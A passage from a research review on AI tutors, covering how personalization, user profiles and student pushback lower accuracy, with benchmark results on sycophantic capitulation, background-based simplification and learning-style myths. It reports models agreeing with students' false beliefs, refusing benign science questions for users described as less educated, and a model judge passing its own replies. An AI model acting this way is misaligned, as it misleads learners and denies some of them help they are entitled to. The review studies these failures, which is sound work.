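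*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that every model it tested left out more of the useful items when it had a user profile or retrieved memories. A student who receives only examples from her favourite sport, for instance, may never see one that would reveal her misunderstanding.

Adapting to preferences can also make the solution itself less accurate. In *PrefDisco* (2025), models solved 65.2 percent of problems correctly without preferences to follow, and 61.8 percent when they were told the user's preferences and had to follow them. When they had to find out the preferences by asking, accuracy fell to 60.1 percent. The study suggests that a preference may prevent a model from using the method it handles best. For example, a tutor that must explain algebra through pictures because a student likes them could make mistakes that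 it wouldn't make with equations.

### Lower accuracy for some users

A few sentences about the user could once change a model's answers to science questions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all long out of date. They placed short user biographies before 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography suggested little education or imperfect English.

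When biographies differed mainly in the user's education, the effect on accuracy varied by model. Claude Opus answered 94.8 percent of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian user but 69.3 percent for a less educated one. GPT-4 scored between 95 and 97 percent with each of these biographies. Llama 3 8B scored much lower with any of them than with none, and among the American users it scored lower for the highly educated one.

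Some of the drop in correct answers came from refusals rather than false statements. Claude Opus refused almost 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it saw no biography. It would not tell one such user which radioactive process nuclear power plants use, although it answered the same question correctly for everyone else. A student who is refused an answer because of her background at least knows to look elsewhere, but she is still worse off.

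Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. In one, a Russian villager wrote that "book learning not my strong" and talked about fishing and old cars. A school profile would more likely contain a grade, a reading level and a note that the student is learning English.

More recent studies suggest that the wider problem persists, though they measure different things. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models about 191,000 versions of real writing requests in more and less fluent English. The quality of the replies differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. The models echoed weaker vocabulary and organisation but didn't copy misspellings. The study used writing tasks and no stored profiles, so it doesn't show whether less fluent students get more false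 facts.

In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), user profiles changed how accurately 11 of 15 models judged emotions, usually for the worse. Several of the stronger models also differed in accuracy between profiles of wealthy, well-connected users and profiles of users facing economic or social barriers. However, judging emotions is very different from explaining a topic such as photosynthesis, so these results may not apply to educational content.

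No one seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment with current models and realistic school profiles, such as "grade 7, learning English". A new version would be fairly easy to run, and it should count false answers separately from refusals.

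## How an AI tutor can confirm a misconception

An AI tutor can confirm a student's misconception without a stored profile, because students often state their mistakes in their questions. Suppose a student writes that a rocket rises by pushing on the air behind it, and asks whether she is right. The tutor confirms her misconception if its reply gives her more reason to believe it. The tutor might agree, find some special sense in which she is "basically right", or move on as if the matter were settled.

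A model can also make a false claim about rockets when nobody has suggested one, which is an ordinary error. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. As with a stored profile, an evaluator can distinguish it from ordinary error by removing the student's belief from the question. If the error disappears, the cause is probably sycophancy.

Tact is different, because it changes the wording of a correction but not its content. A tutor may also delay a correction so that the student can find the problem herself, as the Socratic tutor did in the experiment on constraint equations. This delay confirms the misconception only if the tutor never returns to the mistake.

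A tactful correction can sound very similar to giving in. Suppose the tutor has already explained that a rocket doesn't need air, and the student answers, "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again. Isn't it basically pushing on the air?" The table compares two constructed tutor replies.

| Part of the reply | Tactful correction | Tactful capitulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | "Lots of people think this, and it makes sense, because you can see the exhaust hit the air." | The same words |
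| Physics | "But the air isn't what lifts the rocket. The rocket pushes gas backward, and the gas pushes the rocket forward." | "So yes, you've basically got it. The rocket pushes on the air, and the air pushes back." |
| Next step | "What do you think happens in space, where there's no air?" | "Ready for the next problem?" |

The reply that gives in is just as kind, and it is worded like Newton's third law, so a student who has recently learned about the law may find it more convincing than a plain "yes". A tutor delaying the correction would ask about space first and explain the gas after she answered.

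### Why a learner has to meet the conflict

Conceptual change means replacing one belief about how something works with another, which is harder than adding a new fact. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) draws on a 1982 theory by Posner and colleagues that learners have to confront the inconsistency between their belief and the evidence. The paper uses the term "corrective friction" for supportive feedback that exposes a misconception and repairs it.

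Every launch the student has watched took place in air, so her belief explains all of them and she has no reason to give it up. A rocket that speeds up in space conflicts with that belief. But she also needs an explanation that covers both cases, or she may decide that rockets in space are an exception.

A tutor can keep this conflict from a learner without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which 557 adults tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and between rounds GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, showed them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" can't discover the mistake from 8-10-12, which fits both rules. The sequence 2-8-14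 would disprove the guess.

Even a perfectly logical learner can go wrong here. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers from 2 to 20, with repeats allowed, and the numbers go up by two in only 8 of them. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8-10-12 would have a 1 in 8 chance under the learner's rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true one. By Bayes' rule, seeing it should multiply the odds in favour of her guess by 125. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, the sequence is no evidence for it. Batista and Griffiths prove that examples chosen this way bring a population of such learners no closer to the truth on average, while each learner grows more certain.

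In the experiment, only 5.9 percent of people found the rule when GPT-5.1 behaved normally, compared with 29.5 percent when it showed random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 57 in the second. However, contradiction alone didn't help much. When the model chose sequences that broke the person's guess, 14.1 percent found the rule, which was not reliably more than the 8.4 percent who found it with sequences chosen to fit the guess. Learning that a guess is wrong doesn't show someone what the rule is. The results also may not apply to a term of physics, because the experiment used a five-minute number puzzle, while physics students have held their misconceptions for years.

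### Where the agreeableness comes from

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and often then to produce replies that people prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, this last stage will reward agreement.

There is some evidence that users rate agreeable assistants more highly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) also recount in *Invisible Saboteurs* how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

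Approval may not be the main cause, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

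The result is compatible with OpenAI's account of its own update, because these models were small and companies don't fully disclose how they train their commercial ones. But it suggests that to make a tutor less agreeable, a company would have to look at the example conversations the model learned to imitate, not just ignore students' ratings.

### When a student mentions a wrong answer

A student can shift a model's answer without pressuring it. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five older OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The control prompts contained only the question. The other prompts began with a student's guess, such as "Is it" followed by one of the options, or with two options the student was choosing between.

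When the student mentioned a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, and when she mentioned the right one, it rose by about as much. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, and much weaker in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was affected more than GPT-4o, although it was newer and generally more capable. When a model changed its answer, it usually switched to one the student had mentioned. On one question, GPT-4.1 nano gave the correct option a probability of 63.7 percent in the control condition. When the student suggested a wrong option, the probability of the correct option fell to 1 percent and that of the suggested option rose to 98.9 percent.

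An unsure model can reasonably treat a student's guess as a clue, but a short question hardly seems to justify a change that large. Arvin worries that such tools will speed up students who already know the material and hold back those who don't. The problem is worse here than with memory notes, because a student needs to mention her mistake only once, in the question itself.

The study's design may exaggerate the effect. The models had to answer with a single letter, whereas a tutor that writes out its reasoning might catch the student's mistake. Arvin also gave the models no instructions on how to tutor.

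### Three kinds of pressure

Kasneci and Kasneci tested what happens when a student objects to a correction. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, contains 360 misconceptions, 60 each from maths, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. One language model wrote them and another checked that each was wrong at an introductory level.

Each misconception produces nine short conversations. The student first states the belief tentatively ("Maybe I'm wrong, but..."), plainly or confidently. After the tutor's reply, she applies one of three kinds of pressure:

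- **Context switch:** she brings up an advanced topic in which her belief seems to be true.
- **Authority:** she says that her notes or exam preparation agree with her.
- **Social pressure:** she says that she is stressed or feels stupid, and asks the tutor to confirm her answer.

Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the tutor's second reply. For the main results, they tested two tutors, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 252 of the misconceptions and obtained 4,529 usable replies. The tutors capitulated in 14.1 percent of these replies.

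| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Context switch | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Social pressure | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses, which a school would miss if it saw only that rate. GPT-5.2 might be a worse choice for anxious students, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for students who have picked up advanced terms from videos.

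In one conversation, a student says that x² = 9 has the solution x = 3, and the tutor begins to explain that she needs every number whose square is 9. She then mentions complex analysis, an advanced branch of mathematics where people sometimes pick one root by convention. GPT-5.2 agreed that x = 3 was correct in that setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the advanced setting but kept to the two solutions of ordinary algebra, 3 and −3.

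The student's confidence had little effect on GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to context switches more often when the student was tentative (27.0 percent) than when she spoke plainly (12.3 percent) or confidently (14.3 percent). In chemistry, it gave way in 22 of 42 context-switch conversations with tentative students. Perhaps a hesitant student who mentions an advanced topic seems to be asking about it, so the model answers that question and drops the original one.

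EduFrameTrap has no conversations in which the student responds neutrally to the correction, so it can't show how many of these replies the pressure caused. A model might have ended up agreeing with the student anyway. The clear differences between kinds of pressure do suggest that the student's words affect the reply. Kasneci and Kasneci also publish an instruction for tutors to be kind without validating incorrect claims, but they don't compare results with and without it, so the benchmark doesn't show whether it works.

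### Deciding which replies gave way

Sometimes an AI tutor gives in to a student without saying anything false. In another EduFrameTrap conversation, a student believes that cells need oxygen only for breathing and not to get energy from food. After she says she already feels dumb, GPT-5.2 apologises and tells her she is right, in a general sense, that we need oxygen to breathe. That is true, but it doesn't correct her misconception.

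GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had written the replies, also judged them all. GPT-5.2 passed the oxygen reply because it protected the student's self-esteem, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted it as a capitulation. GPT-5.2 was typically the more lenient judge. Claude flagged about 14 percent of each model's replies. GPT-5.2 flagged only 5.3 percent of Claude's and none of its own, so it would have had a perfect score as a tutor if it had been the only judge.

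The judges disagreed about 530 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci read all of these and classed 520 as capitulations, so most of the 14.1 percent comes from borderline replies. They had also designed the test and were arguing that the problem is serious. Their reading may well be right, but the figure would be more convincing if independent reviewers had settled these cases.

The true rate could also be higher. Kasneci and Kasneci checked a random sample of replies on which the judges had agreed, and overturned the verdict on 10 of the 98 usable replies that both judges had passed. If the same share of all replies that both judges passed were capitulations, the overall rate would be about 23 percent. This extrapolation is rough, because with a sample of 98, anything from about 19 to 29 percent is plausible even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

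Other tests of sycophancy have similar problems. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy rates change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and notes that researchers seldom check their automated judges against people's perceptions. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

### When softening or deferring is right

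Students sometimes have good reason to trust their notes over a tutor. If a student's notes start the natural numbers at 1 and the tutor starts them at 0, the tutor should follow the notes, because mathematicians use both conventions and her teacher will mark her work by one of them. A tutor that kept starting at 0 would confuse her and might make her lose marks.

One of Kasneci and Kasneci's examples is less clear-cut. A student claims that a minimum wage never causes unemployment, and adds that her notes say it has no effect on employment. GPT-5.2 replied that, in that case, this was the correct answer for her course, since economics can have different models. Kasneci and Kasneci classed this as a capitulation, but the reply they preferred, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, also acknowledged that some studies support the notes before stating what the standard model predicts. GPT-5.2 should have told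 her that "never" is too strong, but her teacher may have had good reasons for the claim in the notes. The best reply would probably explain both positions and suggest that she ask which one the course uses.

Correction can also do harm. Kasneci and Kasneci, citing a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi, write that feedback sometimes makes performance worse. If a student feels stupid and stops asking questions, the tutor can't correct anything. A tutor can also push for too long, as LearnLM did when it kept questioning students who wanted to move on.

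This is a good argument for gentle wording, and sometimes for waiting. If a student is in tears the night before an exam, a tutor might reasonably leave a minor misconception until next week, as long as it has some way to return to it, such as a note for the teacher. But the argument doesn't support telling the student that she is right, because a tutor can usually offer the same comfort with a correct explanation, as in the rocket example. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that tutors may be warm, cautious or deferential, and object only when a tutor endorses or substantially blurs something it should have corrected.

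### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest newer test is *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 models 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that support roofs and bridges. The models first solved each problem themselves. They then saw a correct student solution and a message from the student insisting it was wrong because her friends, her professor and the answer key all had a different answer.

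This reverses EduFrameTrap, since the student's work is right and she wrongly believes it contains a mistake. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected between 1.6 percent (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) and 50 percent (GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model) of correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 also confirmed more than 90 percent of the correct solutions.

Skill at solving the problems was a poor guide to how well a model judged students' solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 percent of the problems but confirmed only 78 percent of the correct student solutions. Kasneci and Kasneci discuss the objection that existing tests of factual accuracy are enough, and this result weakens it. A school that chose a tutor for its accuracy could still get one that readily agrees with students' mistakes.

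When the student's work contained an error and she asked neutrally whether it was correct, every model found the error at least 90 percent of the time. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test a student who confidently defends wrong work, the case that matters most for misconceptions. They also didn't ask neutrally about correct work, so some of the rejections may come from a general tendency to look for faults.

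Language models are more likely to give in the longer a user argues. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never gives in and raises a new argument each time. Within five exchanges, four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, asserted the user's false premise, or failed to give the correct position at the start, in 25 to 51 percent of conversations. Within 25 exchanges, the range was 65 to 97 percent. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a model weakening its position. The simulated users weren't students, and few students would argue about one point for 25 exchanges, but five exchanges over a homework problem isn't unusual.

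A tutor sometimes confirms a misconception without any pressure from the student. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes "Agreeable Inaccuracies", in which a tutor affirms a student's false statement with a phrase like "That's a good insight!" Training a model to teach by asking questions evidently doesn't prevent these errors. An AI judge found 83 of them in conversations with SocraticLM, a model built for Socratic tutoring, and 40 in conversations with the model that had the lowest rate.

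### People who worked with an agreeable chatbot

All of these tests used simulated students, but Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. The participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving an imagined emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts.

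People who started with worse rankings got worse recommendations from GPT-4o. Each extra wrong item in a person's first ranking was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the recommendations. The more of a person's errors GPT-4o repeated, the less accurate their final ranking tended to be.

Reusing items in this way could be sycophancy, but Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a model may do so simply because the items are already in the conversation. The experiment also had no condition in which GPT-4o gave advice without discussing the person's own ideas. People with weaker rankings may have asked less useful questions, which could lead to worse advice even if the model never deferred to them.

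Halfway through, everyone watched a video that warned about sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out and to ask for criticism and evidence. Afterwards, GPT-4o was much less likely to rank the second group's wrong items where they had ranked them. But it still recommended as many of their wrong items, and their final rankings were no better than the other group's. Training students to ask better questions may help a little, but on this evidence it doesn't solve the problem.

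Bo and colleagues came closest to showing harm to novices. They asked 24 undergraduates, most of whom had taken an introductory machine learning course, to fix four planted errors in each of two programs that make predictions from data. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, but only the agreeable one had instructions to be sycophantic.

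With the corrective chatbot, students closed an average of 49 percent of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot, they closed 5 percent, which was not reliably above zero. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a mistaken idea, received code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several messages trying to get it to run.

The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Initially wrong beliefs moved towards the truth with the corrective chatbot but didn't change significantly with the agreeable one. This is better evidence that the agreeable chatbot left misconceptions uncorrected than that it reinforced them, because the wrong beliefs didn't reliably get stronger. Bo and colleagues nevertheless describe it as reinforcement.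 The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the corrective one seems mainly to have changed how sure students were.

Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and on average they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. One student blamed their own questions for the agreeable chatbot being less useful. This is worrying for schools that rely on student ratings to choose a tutor. Correction didn't always work. One student insisted that the program wasn't overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely to work well on new ones), ignored the corrective chatbot's accurate advice, and then rated that chatbot unreliable.

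Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have amplified the effect. They encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more mistakes to agree with. The list of misconceptions probably made the other chatbot more corrective than an ordinary one. They also measured beliefs immediately after the task.

### From one agreeable reply to a lasting misconception

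The case for treating this as a serious risk depends on five claims, and the evidence for them gets thinner towards the end.

1. **Students tell AI tutors about their misconceptions.** This is surely true of some students. But Bo and colleagues had to prompt theirs to state their theories, and students who only ask open questions give a tutor less to agree with.
2. **Tutors sometimes agree.** EduFrameTrap and Arvin's experiment support this for older models. Among newer ones, the best rarely gave way in the truss test, while others did so often.
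3. **Students usually don't notice.** In the grading study, programming students usually failed to recognise their own wrong answers once the program had accepted them. Most of Bo and colleagues' students didn't notice the agreement either.
4. **Students still hold the false belief afterwards.** Bo and colleagues' results support this over about a quarter of an hour. In the number puzzle, people also became slightly more confident in guesses that were mostly wrong.
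5. **The belief lasts and gets in the way of later learning.** None of these studies tested this.

Kasneci and Kasneci say that they haven't shown the last step. It could fail if a teacher corrects the student the next day, or if the student gets the question wrong in a test and looks it up. But a student who remembers that the tutor agreed with her might argue with the teacher or assume that the test was marked wrongly.

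Researchers could test the fifth claim without deliberately misleading anyone. They could use multiple-choice questions like Eedi's to find students who hold a particular misconception, then randomly assign them to an ordinary AI tutor or to the same tutor with an added check that catches agreement with false statements. Both groups would answer new questions about the misconception straight afterwards and again six weeks later, after their usual lessons. If the group with the added check did better at first but the difference had disappeared by the second test, normal teaching would be undoing most of the harm. If the difference remained, schools would have a strong reason to test how a tutor responds to a student who keeps insisting on a wrong answer before letting students use it unsupervised.

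## Misjudging the learner's level, background and state

A tutor has to know that a student holds a misconception before correcting it. A language model often has to guess this from very little evidence, and it can misjudge a student in three ways. Suppose a student asks for help with forces. The model may misjudge a relevant skill by assuming that she can add vectors when she can't. It may rely on a fact about a group instead of evidence about her, simplifying the physics because she goes to a rural school. Or it may adapt to a trait that doesn't affect how well she learns, replacing the equations with pictures because her profile says "visual learner".

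These mistakes need different remedies. A good question can correct the tutor's estimate of how well the learner understands vectors. The tutor should give her work more weight than anything it infers from her school's location. A more accurate record of her learning style wouldn't help, because the tutor shouldn't be using it.

### Inferring understanding from short messages

Students often write very little to a tutor, as the Khanmigo trial showed. A reply like "ok" is weak evidence of understanding, because students who are lost write it too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a student followed an explanation, and that 90 percent of students who follow reply "ok", compared with 60 percent of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, "ok" raises the probability that the student understood from 50 to only 60 percent. A correct answer to a practice question would raise it to 82 percent, using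 the slip and guess rates from the earlier knowledge tracing example.

Answers can also be ambiguous. A student who says that 0.4 is larger than 0.35 may understand decimals, or may believe that shorter decimals are always larger. The tutor could find out which by asking her to compare 0.3 and 0.45, because a student with that belief would choose 0.3.

Language models do well at the easier, related task of describing the misconceptions behind common wrong answers. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) used quiz results from 2,069 medical students in five online biomedical courses to identify topics that students consistently found hard. They then gave a model the quiz questions, the students' response patterns and the lecture transcripts, and had it describe the misconceptions behind popular wrong answers. Subject experts rated the descriptions as excellent. Parker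 and Zavala-Cerna also cite a 2024 study by Smart and colleagues, in which GPT-4's explanations of common wrong answers in US national tests corresponded well with those of experienced science teachers.

So a model can generate a convincing reason why many students choose a wrong option without knowing why a particular student chose it. If 60 percent of the students who picked an option hold the misconception and the rest guessed or misread the question, a tutor that always assumes the misconception will be wrong about 40 percent of them. The experts' ratings show only that the descriptions were plausible. The data were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't ask the students what they had been thinking. Neither study tested whether a model can diagnose an individual from a conversation, which is what an AI tutor has to do.

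### GPT-5.2's teaching choices and those of experts

An accurate picture of the learner helps only if the tutor uses it well. Hatchett and colleagues' study of teaching strategies compared GPT-5.2's choices with those of two expert calculus instructors for 50 synthetic learners. Giving the model a description of the learner brought its choices closer to the experts' in all 50 cases. For one learner with exam anxiety and little patience for dull material, the model shifted away from worked examples and guided practice towards goal setting. But the experts still put much more weight than the model did on strategies that respond to the learner rather than the content.

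The method may have created part of this gap. The instructors considered one trait at a time, such as exam anxiety, and chose five strategies for each. The researchers then combined their choices. GPT-5.2 chose five strategies for a whole learner, who also wanted to practise definite integrals. An instructor asked only about anxiety would probably think less about integrals.

The instructors didn't agree closely with each other, either. On average, they shared 2.13 of their five strategies, compared with about 1.1 for two people choosing at random from the 22 strategies. Another pair of instructors might have made GPT-5.2 look better or worse.

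### Simpler explanations for some backgrounds

When a model has no evidence of what a student can do, it may rely on her background instead. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having models teach students described as, for example, "low-income", changing one characteristic at a time. In one task, the model chose from several ready-made explanations at different levels. In another, it wrote its own explanation, whose level the researchers estimated with readability formulas.

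Their bias scores were highest for income and lowest for sex and race. The direction of the bias varied. GPT-4o picked harder texts for disabled students than for non-disabled ones, but wrote simpler explanations for the disabled students. The scores are hard to interpret because the published formula divides each difference by the spread among the groups being compared. Three income groups with explanations at grades 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 would get the same bias score as groups at grades 8, 10 and 12.

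*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to combinations of traits and reported differences in grade levels. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all now old, with 100 invented student profiles from India and 100 from the United States. An Indian profile might combine a student's income, caste, disability, college, home area and whether she was taught in English or in a regional language such as Hindi. The models received no information about how well the student did in the subject.

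Every model gave more complex material to profiles of richer students, with effects between 0.21 and 0.81 SD. The 0.81 comes from a task in which Qwen posed as the student and chose a difficulty level, which isn't what a tutor does. The effects were smaller for explanations that the models wrote themselves.

| Trait | Who received simpler explanations | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Low-income students | Up to 0.42 SD |
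| Language of schooling (India) | Students taught in Hindi or a regional language | 0.14 to 0.26 SD in three models, not significant in GPT-4o |
| Disability | Disabled students in most models, non-disabled students in GPT-OSS 20B | Up to 0.38 SD |
| College | Students at less prestigious colleges | Up to 0.46 SD |
| Caste | No significant difference | – |
| Race | Mostly no significant difference | A few exceptions, up to 0.31 SD |

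The results for caste are less reassuring than they look because caste in India is related to income and to the language of schooling. A model that reacts to those traits would still tend to give lower-caste students simpler explanations.

The models in the audit responded to students' backgrounds even when they had relevant evidence of ability. The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) admit students through a very competitive entrance exam, and one of the audit's two problem sets came from that exam, so attending an IIT is good evidence that a student can handle such problems. Yet the models gave IIT students from lower-income families and disadvantaged castes explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than those they gave their privileged classmates.

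Background would be a poor guide to a student's level even if the groups did differ, and a tutor would usually learn more from the student's answer to a single practice problem. Suppose students who went to school in English scored half a standard deviation higher in physics on average. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random student from the lower-scoring group would still outscore a random student from the other group about 36 percent of the time.

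Gupta and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. This figure is less reliable than the averages because the researchers sampled 100 of the 5,184 possible Indian profiles, and any particular extreme combination can have appeared only a few times.

The large gaps also fit poorly with the other results. Within the IITs, the researchers report a gap of about 2.6 grade levels between students taught in English and those taught in other languages, which is more than the supposed maximum. For GPT-4o-mini, a difference of 0.43 grade levels equalled 0.21 SD. On that scale, 2.6 grade levels would be about 1.3 SD, or five times the largest overall effect they report for language of schooling. The averages support a consistent but modest bias, and the size of the bias against students with several disadvantages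 is uncertain.

### What a grade level measures

The audit's grade levels are an average of the scores from Flesch-Kincaid and two similar formulas. With 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, Flesch-Kincaid gives 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59, or grade 8.0. With 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word, it gives grade 12.3. A writer can therefore move a text from eighth grade to the end of high school by using longer sentences and words, without changing the ideas.

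GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the Indian exam problems averaged a grade level of 11.11 for high-income students and 10.68 for low-income students. By the Flesch-Kincaid formula alone, each extra word per sentence adds 0.39 grade levels, so about one extra word per sentence could account for that difference. A gap of 2.55 grade levels would take six or seven extra words per sentence, which students would probably notice.

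Readability scores are a poor measure of how much thinking a text requires. "Show that there is no last prime" scores about −1, below the first year of school, although solving it requires a mathematical proof. "Additional multiplication exercises are available immediately following this introductory paragraph" scores about 30. Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that complex language is a weaker sign of difficulty in maths than in other subjects, and the later audit used only maths and science problems.

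In one of the audit's examples, Qwen explained how to find the phase angle, a measure of how far the current and voltage are out of step, in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor. The version for a wealthy IIT student from a big city scored 18.7, while the version for a disabled, low-income student at a rural state college scored 8.4. In the first, the calculation began almost at once. The second defined a lamp, a capacitor and a phase angle, and reached its length limit before the advanced steps.

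Failing to finish the solution is a real disadvantage, but the scores don't measure it. The version that scored 18.7 is mostly equations with few full stops, which a readability formula can easily count as very long sentences. Both versions also make the same physics error. They subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The lamp and capacitor voltages in such a circuit peak at different moments, and the correct figure is about 173 volts. The wealthier student's solution was complete and reached the right final answer despite this error.

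The task in which models chose among ready-made problems and solutions comes closer to measuring intellectual demand, so the effect of 0.81 SD deserves some weight even though Qwen was posing as the student. But chosen levels have problems too, since many models in the 2024 study assigned "expert" students a lower level than expected. Teachers could judge the explanations more directly by counting the ideas a student has to combine, or by checking whether each explanation reaches a solution.

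Because only the profile changed, consistent differences between the explanations must come from it. But a study with invented profiles can't measure harm. Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level is best, and they accept that simpler English might help a student who isn't fluent. They object to the models inferring her fluency from her background. Whether simpler explanations hold a student back also depends on how easier material affects her over time.

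These tests may also exaggerate how much an AI tutor in actual use relies on a student's background. If a model has to adapt to a student and knows only her income and caste, it has nothing else to adapt to. The 2024 prompt included an instruction to suit the explanation to the student's "experience and prior knowledge", which encourages the model to guess. A useful follow-up would add the same page of solved problems to every profile. If the gap disappeared, a short quiz at the start might be enough to prevent it. If it remained, developers would have good reason to keep background out of the prompt, though a model might still infer it from the way a student writes.

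### Learning styles and other irrelevant traits

According to the theory of learning styles, people learn better when teaching matches the format they prefer, usually visual, auditory or kinaesthetic (through movement). People do have such preferences, but an experiment can show that matching helps only if it finds that different people learn best from different formats.

Matching a lesson's format to students' preferences is worthwhile only if students with different preferences learn better from different formats. Suppose students who prefer pictures score 80 after studying a diagram and 70 after hearing a recording, while students who prefer listening score 78 and 68. The diagram is better for both groups, so a teacher gains nothing by asking about preferences. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 review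 by Pashler and colleagues among the evidence that such matching has no influence on learning. Some content still needs a particular format whatever the student prefers, such as a diagram for a circuit or sound for French pronunciation.

Belief in learning styles is very common. Richter and colleagues cite a survey in which 93 percent of teachers in the UK and 96 percent in the Netherlands endorsed the idea. Even Parker and Zavala-Cerna describe adaptive learning as tailoring material to students' "needs and learning styles". A teacher filling in a learner profile could easily write "visual learner", which the model would then either use or ignore.

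Richter and colleagues tested free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 myths about learning and the brain. They asked directly whether each myth was true, and also asked practical questions that assumed it was, such as a teacher's request for resources for "my visual learners". They counted a reply to a practical question as an error if it didn't point out the myth. They then repeated the practical questions with an extra instruction.

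| Question | ChatGPT errors | DeepSeek errors | Gemini errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Practical question that assumes the myth | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| The same, with a request for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| The same, with a request to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

The models did better on the direct questions than teachers, who typically get 40 to 60 percent wrong. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports a similar result. But when a practical request contained a myth, the same models usually went along with it, so direct questions are a poor way to check an AI tutor.

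Some errors in the table are more serious than others. A teacher who asks for visual resources and gets good diagrams can use them with the whole class, even if the response doesn't correct the learning-styles myth. The myth does more harm if a tutor stops giving a "visual learner" written explanations, or if teachers spend hours making three versions of each lesson. The percentages cover all 20 myths, so the rate for learning styles alone could be quite different.

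Asking for scientific evidence helped much less than asking the model to correct unsupported assumptions. Developers can put the request for corrections in a tutor's standing instructions. But as in the earlier tests with persistent users, a model may give way when someone argues. In a sample conversation from *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a model replies that there is little evidence for learning styles. The other speaker then claims that a Stanford laboratory uses the idea to train chief executives. The model's next reply refers to "ongoing debate" and says that some studies may suggest benefits, although the speaker has given no evidence about learning.

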